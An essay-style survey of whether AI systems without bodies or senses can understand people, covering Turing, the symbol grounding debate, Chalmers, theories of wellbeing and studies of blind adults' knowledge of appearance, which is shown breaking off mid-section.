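# Embodiment and sensory limits: what an AI system without a human body can understand about people

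## The question and its terms

Embodiment means having a body that senses and acts in the world. Most artificial intelligence (AI) systems have no such body. They learn about people from text, images and recordings, and have never gone hungry, slept badly or cared for a sick child. Philosophers, psychologists and engineers disagree about how much this matters. Some hold that such a system cannot understand people at all, others that written sources can supply whatever it lacks. Many of the arguments conflate several different claims. The question matters in practice because people now ask these systems for advice about their health, work and marriages.

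In his 1948 report "Intelligent Machinery", unpublished until 1970, the British mathematician Alan Turing considered how to build a thinking machine. As the roboticist Rodney Brooks recounts in *Alan Turing on Embodied Intelligence*, one way was to take a whole man and replace every part of him with machinery: television cameras, microphones, loudspeakers, wheels, and a digital computer so large that it would have to control the rest from a distance. Turing thought this was probably the "sure" way, but he noted that the creature "would still have no contact with food, sex, sport" and much else that interests human beings. He also judged the project too slow and impractical, and suggested finding out what a "brain" more or less without a body could do in five fields: games such as chess, the learning of languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics. Brooks, who has spent his career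 on the approach that Turing set aside, thinks this list set much of the early direction of AI research.

Cameras and wheels would have given Turing's machine senses and movement, but not an appetite. The report thus contains a distinction that later writers often overlook, between a machine that cannot perceive or reach something and one to which it could not matter.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The interrogator cannot see, touch or hear either of them, and Turing counted it an advantage that this draws a fairly sharp line between physical and intellectual capacities. He also suggested building a simple "child machine" and educating it. Such a machine might have no legs and possibly no eyes, but he saw little reason to worry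 because of Helen Keller, the American writer who lost her sight and hearing in infancy. He wrote that her example shows that education can take place provided that teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means.

The example proves less than Turing needed. Keller could feel her teacher spelling words into her hand, and she also had taste, smell, a body that moved about, and all the ordinary needs. Her case is good evidence that a person can do without both sight and hearing, but it is not evidence about a pupil with no senses and no needs. Turing made a related concession when he discussed the complaint that no machine could enjoy strawberries and cream. He thought it would be idiotic to try to build one that did, but that this inability contributes to others, such as the difficulty of a person and a machine developing the same kind of friendliness as two people. He ended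 the paper by recommending two approaches without choosing between them. One was to start a machine on something abstract, like chess. The other was to buy it the best sense organs available and teach it English by pointing at things and naming them.

### What current systems take in

Researchers did try both, and the method that produced today's assistants sits closer to the bodiless "brain". A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, that engineers train to predict text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training then reduces the quantity

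−log p(next token | preceding tokens),

averaged over the whole body of text. The quantity is large when the model gave a low probability to the word that the writer in fact used, and each adjustment makes the writer's actual word a little more probable. Developers follow this with a further stage of training. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists instruction examples, reinforcement learning data (which reward some outputs over others) and records of human preferences as the material for it.

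This procedure doesn't involve a body, but people with bodies wrote nearly all of the original text. Across billions of pages, the sentence "I'm exhausted" appears near mentions of newborn babies, night shifts, chemotherapy, marathons and divorces, and what follows it differs from case to case. A model that predicts those continuations well must have learned a good deal about how tiredness relates to sleep, illness and bad temper. It learned this secondhand, from testimony, meaning what people say or write about their own lives.

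A multimodal model takes in images, sound or video as well as text. Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025) describe the usual design in *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models*. An encoder turns the picture or sound into lists of numbers, a connecting component converts those lists to the language model's internal format, and the language model processes them together with the words. Models often simplify video. Google's open model Gemma 4 31B, for example, processes it as a sequence of still frames, according to NVIDIA's *gemma-4-31b-it*. A photograph of a tired face and the word "tired" therefore both reach the language model as lists of numbers in the same format.

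OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under European law, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. Part of the audio and video entered training as transcripts, captions or other descriptions, so the model received that part as text. Some of the data is synthetic, meaning that earlier models produced it, which puts it one step further from a human author. OpenAI left blank the official form's box for other kinds of data, where a company could enter touch or smell.

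The channels are narrower in use than in training. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* lists text and images as inputs and text as output, along with tools that let the model search the web, search files and operate a computer. Anthropic's Claude models also take text and images and return text, according to Microsoft's *claude-fable-5*. Other products take in more. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate* describes a model that holds a spoken conversation, follows a live camera or screen, and can speak unprompted when the scene changes. Google is also putting the model into smart glasses. Aira, whose app connects blind people with human interpreters over video, is testing a prototype that calls out new details as they come into view. Even Gemini Robotics ER 2, which Google DeepMind (2026) trained on extra data for reasoning about physical tasks, takes in only text,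 images, video and audio.

A current system may read, see, hear and look things up. None of these products lists touch, smell, taste, temperature or any signal from inside a living body among its inputs. Sensory confinement is the condition of being able to learn about the world only through a fixed set of input channels and stored data.

### Four things a system may lack

Complaints about bodiless AI tend to group several separate deficiencies under one name, though fixing one would not fix the others. *AI, embodiment and neuroscience* (2026), a collection of interviews from the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre, a London research institute, contains three typical examples. Matthew Whiteway of Columbia University stresses the need for several senses, through which people come to share an understanding of their surroundings. Kishore Kuchibhotla of Johns Hopkins University stresses the close link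 between brains and movement. Juan Alvaro Gallego of Imperial College London stresses purpose, and allows that a being in a realistic enough digital world might have purposes without a physical body.

Suppose that late one evening someone types "I'm exhausted" to an AI assistant, and nothing more.

The assistant may lack a *sense channel*. The typed words leave out the flat voice, the grey face and the long pause before answering, any of which might help a friend tell whether this was a grumble or a collapse. A microphone and a camera would convey much of that, but not a clammy hand or the smell of drink.

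An AI system may lack the *power to act*. It cannot take the baby for an hour. Less obviously, it cannot find things out by acting, as a visitor does by opening the fridge and seeing that it is empty. A person also has a fixed set of senses, but can go into the next room and use them there. This lack is a matter of degree. A conversational system can ask a question and wait for the reply, and one that operates a computer could, with permission, check the writer's calendar and move tomorrow's first meeting.

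It may lack *internal needs*. The assistant does not tire over the day and need rest. Kadambi and colleagues call the missing feature internal embodiment, which means having internal states, such as hunger or fatigue in animals, that the system monitors and must regulate. They distinguish it from external embodiment, which concerns interaction with the outside world, and observe that most AI research has pursued only the external kind. On their account, signals from inside the body are more than one extra sense, because an animal must keep the quantities they measure within narrow limits or die. It is much harder to say what the assistant would miss here than in the other cases, because the causes, signs and remedies of fatigue are all in print. If anything is missing, it is a grasp of why fatigue matters or a readiness to care about it, and it is disputed whether either depends on having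 needs of one's own.

Finally, the assistant may lack *facts about the present situation*. The writer may be a nurse coming off her fourth night shift who is also studying for a further qualification during the day. She may be anaemic without knowing it, or she may mean that she is worn out by her marriage, not that she needs sleep. She would write the same two words in each case. A human stranger who received the message would lack these facts too, despite having working senses and long experience of being tired, so the lack does not come from having no body. Two more sentences from the nurse would help both the stranger and the assistant. Training cannot supply these facts in advance, because a model learns from text about people in general, and OpenAI says that it filters its data to reduce personal information.

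A telephone counsellor has needs but cannot see the caller, while a surveillance camera on a motorised mount has a sensor and some power to act but no needs. Anyone who argues that an AI system cannot understand people because it has no body therefore has to explain whether the problem is a lack of needs, senses or power to act.

### Four meanings of "understanding a person"

The other half of the claim is just as loose. To say that someone understands the nurse may mean any of the following.

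1. They use the relevant words correctly.
2. They can predict what she will do, say or feel.
3. They know what her experience is like.
4. They can judge what is good for her.

Using words correctly includes knowing that "exhausted" is stronger than "tired", that patience and bank accounts can also be exhausted, and that "so you'll be going dancing, then" is a joke when said to someone exhausted. Turing proposed testing this sort of understanding with an oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether a pupil understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his imaginary example, an examiner asks a machine that writes sonnets why it compared someone to a summer's day when "a winter's day" would also scan. The machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. The examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, and the machine answers that the phrase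 means a typical one. An examinee who can keep answering like this has command of the words by any ordinary standard. Some philosophers argue that this is not enough for the words to mean anything to the machine, because symbols must be connected to what they stand for by something other than more symbols.

Predicting what people do is a separate ability. A statistician who has never met a nurse could use an employer's records to predict that nurses on a fourth night shift will make more mistakes and call in sick more often. Language models have an advantage here because they are trained to predict, but they learn to predict what people write, and people do not write down everything they do.

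When people say "you can't understand, you've never been through it", they usually mean experiential knowledge, which is knowing what an experience is like for the person who has it. This knowledge is separate from the other accomplishments. A colleague who has worked the same shifts may know exactly how the nurse feels and still give her terrible advice, and a father can often tell that a baby needs to sleep without knowing what it is like to be that baby. The inference from "this system has never been tired" to "this system cannot advise the tired" needs a further premise, that nobody can judge how good or bad a condition is for a person without having felt it. That premise may be true, but it is not obvious, and people who offer the short version of the argument seldom defend it.

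Whether AI systems are conscious is a different question from all of these, because it concerns what the system experiences, if anything, rather than what it can know about the nurse. A conscious machine might have experiences so unlike hers that it found fatigue baffling, while a machine with no experience might still predict her collapse to the hour. The two questions are still connected, because if experiential knowledge comes only from having had the experience, a system that experiences nothing has none of it. Turing faced a related objection from the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who would not accept that a machine equalled a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it had felt. Turing replied that, taken to the extreme, this standard would stop anyone from being sure that other people think. He admitted that there was some mystery about consciousness but did not believe one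 had to solve it before asking what machines could do, and it is reasonable to take the same approach here.

### What an adviser would have to know

Judging what is good for someone is the kind of understanding with the most at stake, and what it requires depends on what makes something good for a person. Wellbeing is how well a person's life goes for that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* distinguishes it from moral worth. Giving money to charity may be a good thing to do, but that doesn't settle whether it was good for the giver. A person's interests are the things that make her life go better or worse, whether or not she is aware of them. Since the philosopher Derek Parfit's 1984 work, it has been standard to sort theories of wellbeing into three families.

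Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham measured both by their duration and intensity, so an adviser who followed him would need to know how bad the nurse's tiredness feels, how long it will last, and how these compare with the satisfactions of qualifying. Experiential knowledge, or some substitute for it such as the nurse's own report, matters more under hedonism than under other theories of wellbeing. John Stuart Mill thought that some pleasures are better in quality than others, and he left the ranking to "competent judges" who have experienced both. An adviser that has had no pleasures could not be one of these judges, although it could perhaps read their judgments.

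Robert Nozick argued against hedonism by imagining a machine that would give you any experiences you liked for the rest of your life, while you believed them to be real. He thought that plugging in would be a great mistake. If he was right, an adviser could know everything about how the nurse's life feels from the inside and still miss something that matters, such as whether the friends she relies on are really her friends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions against dismissing hedonism on the basis of this one case. Hedonists can reply that people who value real activities for their own sake tend to get more pleasure from them, which would explain why plugging in seems like a mistake without showing that it is one.

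Desire theorists hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Economists adopted this view partly because choices are easier to observe than pleasures. That should also appeal to someone building an adviser without a body, since what people say and do gives evidence of what they want. But the nurse wants, right now, to give up her course and never open a textbook again, and it would be rash to conclude that giving up is best for her. Desire theorists therefore consider her desires over a whole life and give priority to those about its general shape. The case of the orphan monk suggests that this is still not enough. He has lived in a monastery from the earliest age, and when he is offered work outside as a cook or a gardener, he chooses to stay because he has no conception of the alternatives. Desire theorists usually respond by counting the desires a person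 would have if she were fully informed. An adviser must then know what the nurse wants, how her wants rank, and how they would change if she knew what other lives are open to her. Little of this requires having been tired, but it does require a great deal of information about her, including some that she does not have herself.

According to objective list theories, certain things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people for reasons beyond the pleasure they bring or the desires they satisfy. An adviser needs the right list and needs to know how the nurse is doing on each item, such as whether she is learning anything and whether she still sees her friends. An AI system could in principle learn both by reading books and asking her. Critics find these theories elitist because they imply that something can be good for a person who neither enjoys it nor wants it. One reply is a hybrid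 theory, on which the listed items benefit people only when they also bring pleasure or satisfy desires. This compromise is attractive but harder to apply, because the adviser must know both what is worth having and whether the nurse is in any condition to enjoy it at the end of this week.

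## Whether words have meaning for a system without senses

An AI adviser can ask the nurse how she is doing, but it can learn from her answer only if her words mean something to it. Some philosophers and cognitive scientists argue that words can't mean anything to a system that knows them only through other words.

1. A word has meaning for a system only if something connects it to what it stands for.
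2. Only sensing or acting can make that connection.
3. A model trained on text alone neither senses nor acts.
4. Therefore its words mean nothing to it.

This connection is usually called grounding if it does not run only through other symbols. The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to find a false premise.

### A dictionary, a room and an octopus

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named this difficulty in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He was writing about the AI programs of the day, which rearranged symbols according to explicit rules. Such rules depend only on a symbol's shape, not on its meaning. A person can interpret the output, but the meaning then comes from the person, as it does with the marks in a book.

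Harnad asked his readers to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Every string of characters leads only to more strings of characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them is about. The task would be very hard but possible for an adult who already speaks English. Codebreakers have managed something like it with ancient languages because they bring a first language and a knowledge of the world. Harnad thought it was impossible for a learner with no first language, and he thought a purely symbolic program was in that position.

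Harnad's remedy was to tie some words to the senses. Someone who can tell horses from mules and donkeys by sight has, in effect, a filter that keeps only the features of the image that distinguish a horse, and "horse" can serve as the name of whatever passes through it. Other words can then be learned from descriptions. A child who can already pick out horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from one sentence. Harnad suggested neural networks as a natural candidate for learning such filters, so he was objecting to systems that have only symbols, not to neural networks as such.

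Harnad offered his dictionary as a companion to the Chinese Room, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines a program that answers questions in Chinese so well that nobody can tell its replies from a native speaker's. If he carried out the program by hand, matching Chinese characters by their shapes and passing the results back, he would produce perfect Chinese without understanding any of it. A computer running the same program does nothing that he doesn't do, so Searle concludes that it doesn't understand Chinese either.

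According to the robot reply, Searle's Chinese room shows only that a program shut up in a room cannot understand. If the computer were put in a robot with cameras and limbs, its symbols would connect to the things it sees and handles. Searle answered that he could sit inside the robot too. The camera's signals would reach him as more symbols, some of the symbols he sent back would move the arms, and he would still not understand Chinese.

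In *Language writ large*, his 2025 dialogue with ChatGPT, Harnad thinks Searle's argument fails when it is applied to a robot. Searle can take a computer's place because a program is the same whoever runs it. But turning light into a signal or closing a hand around a cup is not a program, so nobody can become the robot just by following its instructions. The disagreement bears on current multimodal models, which receive pictures as lists of numbers. On Searle's view, those numbers are just more symbols, like the slips of paper passed into the Chinese room.

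The computational linguists Bender and Koller (2020) argued in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on linguistic form "has a priori no way to learn meaning". They used "form" for the observable marks of language and "meaning", as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, for the relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them. Most people working on language models know this version of the argument, which includes a story about an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at statistical patterns and learns to predict how B will answer A. Eventually it cuts B off and answers in B's place.

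The octopus handles small talk well. Then, as *To Dissect an Octopus* retells the story, A builds a coconut catapult, sends detailed instructions for making one, and asks what B thinks of it. In another scenario, an angry bear is chasing A, who has grabbed a couple of sticks and asks how to use them. Bender and Koller expect the octopus to have nothing useful to say, because it has never come across a bear, a stick or a coconut.

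The octopus in the bear attack example has never encountered a bear and has read almost nothing about them, because its only text is the islanders' messages. A person with excellent eyesight who grew up where there were no bears and had read only those messages would do no better. Large language models have read many accounts of bear attacks, along with advice from park rangers, and now routinely answer questions about them. Bender and Koller also predicted that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test of intelligence. That prediction about behaviour now looks wrong. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which language models passed the Turing test. One can still hold that excellent advice about bears would mean nothing to the system that sent it, but that conclusion would rest on the argument's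 premises and not on the bear example.

### Does meaning need a link to the world?

The cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi and the AI researcher Felix Hill reject the idea that a word needs a connection to what it stands for. Chalmers (2024) reports in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* that they offer conceptual role as an alternative to reference. On this view, a word's meaning is its place in a network of other words and the inferences people draw between them. "Exhausted" means what it does because it implies "tired", rules out "fresh", follows naturally on four night shifts and gives a reason to rest. A model trained on text could learn all of these relations.

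The conceptual role view is most plausible for words like "if" and "therefore", which don't refer to objects. Harnad agrees that such words need no grounding, but he estimates that they make up no more than about 5% of the vocabulary. For the rest, the philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask what makes one network of representations the right one for our world when indefinitely many are internally consistent. A long fantasy saga can be as consistent as an encyclopaedia. Something outside the network has to pick out the encyclopaedia, and this seems very similar to the link that conceptual role was supposed to replace.

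How much a learner could get from relations between expressions is partly a mathematical question. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, answered it for some artificial languages. They started from the checks that programmers write into their code, such as `assert x == 3`. Programmers expect these checks to pass, so someone reading the raw code gets hints about what it does. Merrill and colleagues then imagined the best possible supply of hints. Write ⟦e | κ⟧ for the value of an expression e in a context κ, meaning the text on either side of it. The learner never sees any values. It may only submit pairs of expressions to an oracle that never errs, which returns

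1 if ⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧, and 0 otherwise.

The learner must turn each expression into a representation. A second procedure, without access to the oracle, must then determine from any two representations and a context whether the expressions have the same value in that context. Merrill and colleagues call this emulation and treat it as a stand-in for understanding.

Suppose a language consists of whole numbers and plus signs, and 2+6 has the value 8 wherever it occurs. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order and asks whether each one has the same value as 2+6. The first match is "8", so the learner represents 2+6 by the position of "8" in the list. It gives 4+4 and 3+5 the same position, and 4+5 a different one. The search always ends, because it will reach 2+6 itself if it finds no match sooner. This procedure works for any strongly transparent language, meaning one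 in which an expression has the same value in every context where it can occur. But the learner finds out only which expressions have the same value, not how they relate to quantities of real things such as apples.

Transparency fails as soon as a language has variables. In `x = 2; x + 6` the value of x depends on the line before. Merrill and colleagues built a family of languages out of short Python programs that contain a hidden quantity M, which is either some whole number or infinity. Each program defines a function that checks whether a number n is less than M, and the learner has to represent that function so that one can tell, for every n, whether its output equals True. Suppose the learner asks about values of n up to a million and the answer is always yes. M could be infinite, or it could be two million. The learner gets the same answers and builds the same representation either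 way, so the representation must give a wrong result in one of the two cases when n is three million. No finite number of questions is enough, because M could always be a finite number larger than any n the learner has tried.

Merrill and colleagues conclude that assertions do not in general carry enough information to recover meaning. They make no strong claim about natural language, but expect it to be, if anything, harder than code. Some of their assumptions make the task easier than learning a real language, and others make it harder. Their learner has an oracle that never lies, which no reader of the internet has, and natural words such as "I", "it", "here" and "tired" constantly depend on context. But the learner also counts as failing unless it is right in every one of infinitely many cases, a standard people hardly meet with a word like "tall". Their model also assumes that an expression's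 value depends only on the surrounding text, never on the state of the world. The learner lacks a way to run the program, print M and look at the result. That is not exactly the same as lacking a body, and many language models can now run code.

### Can anything but the senses make the link?

David Chalmers disputes the premise that only sensing or acting can connect thought to anything. He asks whether there could be a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never been able to sense and has no mental images. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna described an earlier version, a "floating man" who comes into existence fully formed in empty space, with his sight veiled and his limbs held apart so that they do not touch. Avicenna was sure that this man would affirm his own existence. The floating man isn't quite a pure thinker, since he could see if someone removed the veil, so Chalmers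 imagines an AI system with no inputs that thinks about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two and eventually proves that there are infinitely many primes.

The idea of a system that thinks without having senses involves no contradiction, and Chalmers argues that such a system is therefore possible unless something about the nature of thinking rules it out. He considers several theories that might rule it out, including that all concepts are partly sensory, that all thought depends on relations to one's surroundings, and that all thinking involves the body. For each theory, he finds decent evidence that it holds for some concepts or thoughts, but little that it holds for all of them. An opponent might say that thinking has an essence we have yet to discover, and that the system would only be doing something similar, which Chalmers calls "schminking". He replies that schminking would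 be on a par with thinking for most purposes.

Chalmers's argument will not persuade readers who doubt that being able to conceive of something shows it is possible. Human cases don't support the argument either, since Chalmers grants that a person born with no senses at all, including the sense of their own body, would very probably never come to think. He concludes only that a lack of senses does not by itself rule out thought, and he leaves open whether any language model thinks.

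The limits Chalmers concedes matter more here than the arithmetic. A pure thinker could have the ideas of self, cause, truth and law, and could speculate about the structure of the universe. It could not fully possess the concepts *red*, *loud*, *painful*, *walking* or *dancing*, and it could not know how to ride a bicycle. It also could not think about Barack Obama or water, because it has no connection to either. With language, it could think about both, much as people acquire such concepts from newspapers. It would still have only a partial grasp of *red*, like Mary, the scientist in a well-known thought experiment who has learned the whole physics of colour inside a black-and-white room. Numbers are the easiest case for Chalmers, but an adviser needs many words like "exhausted", which is among the hard cases.

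*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) draws on the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam to explain why reading about Obama could be enough to think about him. If ants crawling over sand happen to trace the words "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", they have said nothing. But suppose Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts you the same sentence after reading it in a one-line article, which is all he has ever seen about Peano. He has said something false about Peano, since Gödel proved it. Luke has no experience of Peano and couldn't tell him from Gödel, and his only substantial belief about Peano is wrong. His word still refers to Peano because he picked it up from a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano himself.

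The same holds for kinds of thing. Many English speakers cannot tell an elm from a beech, but when one of them points at an elm and calls it a beech, the statement is false, so the speaker's word "beech" must still mean beeches. The speaker relies on experts to know the difference. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that text works for a language model as the article did for Luke, because its words have a history of use that connects them to the world whether or not the model has any access to it. They end by imagining Izzy, who has been confined since birth to a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen. He learns to write messages such as "Get me out of here!", and most people would say that he means them.

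Izzy's case may be persuasive partly because he is human. The chamber has taken away his senses but not his hunger or fear, and it is easy to believe that he wants to get out. Mandelkern and Linzen's account applies only if a language model belongs to a community of speakers, which they leave open. Belonging may require some intention, however slight, to use words as the community does. Ants have no such intention and children do, but it is hard to say whether models do. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) opposes their view and considers whether reference depends on a speaker's communicative intentions.

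If inherited reference works, it requires little of the model. When a model writes that the nurse is exhausted, its sentence is then about exhaustion and can be true or false, unlike what the ants produce. This implies little about whether the model understands exhaustion, since Luke can refer to Peano without being able to tell anyone anything useful about him.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also require that states inside the model be about things in the world, regardless of how anyone interprets them. They distinguish five kinds of grounding. Sensorimotor grounding ties words to perceptions or movements. The others connect representations to other representations, to what speakers share in conversation, to stores of knowledge and, in referential grounding, to the things themselves. They argue that the symbol grounding problem concerns only referential grounding. The final version of their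 paper, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), gives two conditions for it. The state must carry information about the thing, as smoke carries information about fire, and it must have a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information. Certain cells in the visual system evolved to respond to edges, so they can be wrong when they fire where there is no edge, whereas smoke has no such function and so cannot be wrong about fire.

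To challenge the idea that senses are what matters, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a brain implant, the sensorigraph, that records everything a person ever perceives and every movement the person makes. Engineers fit millions of people with it from birth and train a network on the recordings to predict the next few seconds. This network would have as much sensorimotor grounding as anyone could ask for. Yet, like a language model, it would only continue sequences produced by people's lives, and it would have touched nothing itself. They grant that its data would carry far more information about the world than text does, but they regard this as a difference of degree. That seems right, and it changes the question from whether words can have meaning without senses to how much information about the world is lost when people write it down.

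### Do language models sense or act?

The premise that a text-trained model neither senses nor acts depends on what counts as a sense. Chalmers separates the ordinary notion into input from outside, a certain kind of experience, and a picture-like form of representation. Text is input from outside, so if input is enough, a language model has one unusual sense that takes in only language. If a sense requires experience, it is far from obvious that adding a camera would give the model a sense.

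In later training on human feedback, one thing developers reward is accuracy, which depends on how the world is. In a 2026 post with the same title as their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this supplies the history of selection their theory requires. Internal states that help the model produce true answers survive this training because they carry information about the world. More tentatively, they suggest that prediction alone may be enough in domains with strict rules. For example, a model trained only to predict legal moves in a board game can develop internal states that track the positions of the pieces and affect which moves it produces.

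A comment under the post, by Wolfgang Stegemann, objects that the meaning still comes from the people who wrote the text, set the targets and read the results. A thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept this point about understanding, because they claim only that the states represent something. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding then achieves, if it is no evidence that the model understands. Grounding offers a reply to the charge that the model's words are about nothing, but it does not prove that the model knows what it is talking about.

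A multimodal model can receive a picture of a bear, but images may not settle whether words have meaning for it. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) traces how models form links between words and scenes. In the middle layers of the network, components called attention heads gather information about the surroundings from the input and use it to help predict the right word. The effect also appeared in dialogue with images, and in two types of network but not in a third, older type. This is good evidence that models learn to link words to scenes without anyone setting them that goal. It is less clear whether this amounts to grounding in Harnad's sense, because the heads connect the word to a representation of the scene.

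Coelho Mollo and Millière say that image input and a robot body are neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's words to have meaning. A model with a camera may still represent only patterns of pixels, and a language model attached to a robot gains nothing just because the robot moves. They are more favorable to recent robot models, whose training links perception and action to success or failure at a task. Chalmers notes that the text-only version of GPT-4 and the version that also took images did about equally well on written exams. A powerful model can also translate easily between pictures and descriptions, and it processes both in much the same way. He therefore asks why one format should bring sensory concepts and the other should not. He tentatively leans towards saying that a text-only model that reads an image file translated into text is already doing something like sensing.

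### Harnad's reply, and a rival conclusion

None of this has changed Harnad's mind. In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025), Luciano Floridi, Jia and Tohmé argued that language models get round the grounding problem without solving it, and that they can only subtract from the grounding human language already has, by making things up. In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding* (2025), Harnad agreed that models lack grounding, but he called their use of nearly everyone's writings "cheating".

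Harnad's case rests on a distinction between direct and indirect grounding. People ground some words directly, by trial and error with the things themselves, learning which ones to eat and which to leave alone. They ground the rest indirectly, through definitions. Studies of dictionaries suggest that the directly grounded words can be few, perhaps 1,000, mostly ones that children learn early, and that definitions built from them can reach every other word. A language model has not grounded even these, so definitions cannot help it, because a definition helps only a learner who already knows what its words refer to. Harnad also doesn't think engineers can repair this by attaching sensors to a finished model, because grounding has to start at the bottom. In an undated post, *"Body Awareness"?*, he compares that plan to a man-of-war jellyfish trailing connections from individual words down to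 the world.

It is hard to deny that definitions must eventually rest on something other than more definitions. The disagreement is over whether learners must have that grounding in their own heads. Mandelkern and Linzen describe a speaker who cannot tell elms from beeches and relies on botanists for the distinction. Harnad can answer that this speaker has at least encountered trees. Izzy has not encountered anything, so a reader who thinks Izzy's words have meaning has rejected the requirement that learners ground words themselves.

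Ma and Narayanan argue that intelligence requires grounding but not a body. By intelligence they mean having motivation, predicting, understanding cause and effect, and learning from experience. They argue that prediction needs no grounding, since language models predict without it. Motivation does need grounding, because symbols alone contain no ranking of better and worse. Understanding causes requires acting and observing what happens, and learning from experience requires some measure of success. In their view, a digital environment with consistent rules can provide all of these. They imagine an agent on a server that browses the web, writes its own tools, and has to earn a certain sum by a deadline. It sells code fixes, compares its returns and shifts its effort to whatever pays best, while a human helper moves the money and gets it past websites that block bots.

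The argument is convincing for files and invoices. The agent can delete a file and find it gone, and it is hard to see what a hand would add. But the agent does act, though not with a body, so the argument is a weaker objection than it may appear to the premise that only sensing or acting can ground a word. The argument also has to be assessed word by word. An agent with access to the hospital's rota might ground "night shift" in something it can inspect and change, but its environment contains only signs of exhaustion, such as what the nurse writes and when she writes it. Ma and Narayanan would not regard this as an objection, because they count emotion as a feature of human intelligence, not of intelligence in general, and say that an uncaring algorithm could be intelligent.

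### If the argument succeeded

Suppose that all three premises are true, and the nurse types her two words. The model replies with a question about how long this has been going on, the fact that anaemia can cause lasting fatigue, and a suggestion to have a blood test. None of this means anything to the model, but the nurse understands the reply and can have the test. Harnad himself says that a system with no grounding can supply a grounded learner with explanations, as a dictionary or textbook does. Chalmers's 2023 debate slides, *do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?*, distinguish b-understanding, which is behaving as if one understood, from e-understanding, which is having the experience of understanding. The grounding argument doesn't bear on b-understanding, so it gives no reason to expect bad predictions or bad advice. Finding out whether text leaves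 particular gaps in a model's knowledge of the senses requires measurement.

The argument is also too general to support the usual complaint that machines can't understand people in particular. It applies to "isotope" and "mortgage" as much as to "grief". Someone who would let an AI system explain a tax form but thinks it absurd for one to discuss a bereavement must be relying on a different argument.

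Harnad's remedy is a robot that can pick out and deal with the things its words refer to as well as a person can. Such a robot could tell a tired face from a rested one, look after a baby for an hour and use the word "tired" correctly. Harnad says that passing this test would still leave open whether the robot felt anything. People who say a machine cannot understand a nurse because it has never worked a night shift are asking for something that eyes and hands would not give it.

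## What can be learned about the senses from language alone

In the seventeenth century John Locke argued that no amount of explanation could make a blind person understand light and colour. He thought a blind person who learned that marigolds are yellow might say so correctly while believing that "yellow" meant the flower's texture. Locke was guessing, but psychologists can now test his claim by asking people blind from birth what they know about how things look. These people have listened to sighted people all their lives, so their answers indicate how much a learner can pick up about a missing sense from language. A model trained only on text is a more extreme case because it also lacks touch and hearing. Tests of this kind can show which facts a model gets wrong, but not whether its words have meaning.

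### People born blind

*Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019) tested 20 adults blind from birth and 20 sighted adults of similar age and education. Participants ranked animals by size and by height. They sorted cards naming 30 animals into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. They also picked which of three animals differed most in shape from the other two, and said whether each animal had skin, scales, feathers or fur.

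The two groups agreed on much that few blind people can have learned by touch. Fifteen of the 20 blind participants and 19 of the 20 sighted ones judged elephants to be bigger than rhinos, though only the sighted consistently judged bears to be bigger than cows. To compare the piles, Kim and colleagues counted how often each group had put each pair of animals together, then correlated the two sets of figures. A correlation of 1 means that the figures rise and fall perfectly in step, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and only 0.35 for colour. Sighted participants made a white pile of polar bears, sheep and swans, and a pink one of pigs and flamingos, but the blind participants' piles showed no such groups.

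Blind and sighted people agreed less about colour than about texture or shape, even though colour was the easiest of the three to put into words. Kim and colleagues measured how easy each feature was to describe by asking sighted participants to label their piles and calculating the probability that two labels, drawn at random, would be the same word. It was 0.47 for colour, 0.17 for texture and 0.11 for shape. If blind people learned appearances by remembering descriptions, we would expect them to do best on colour.

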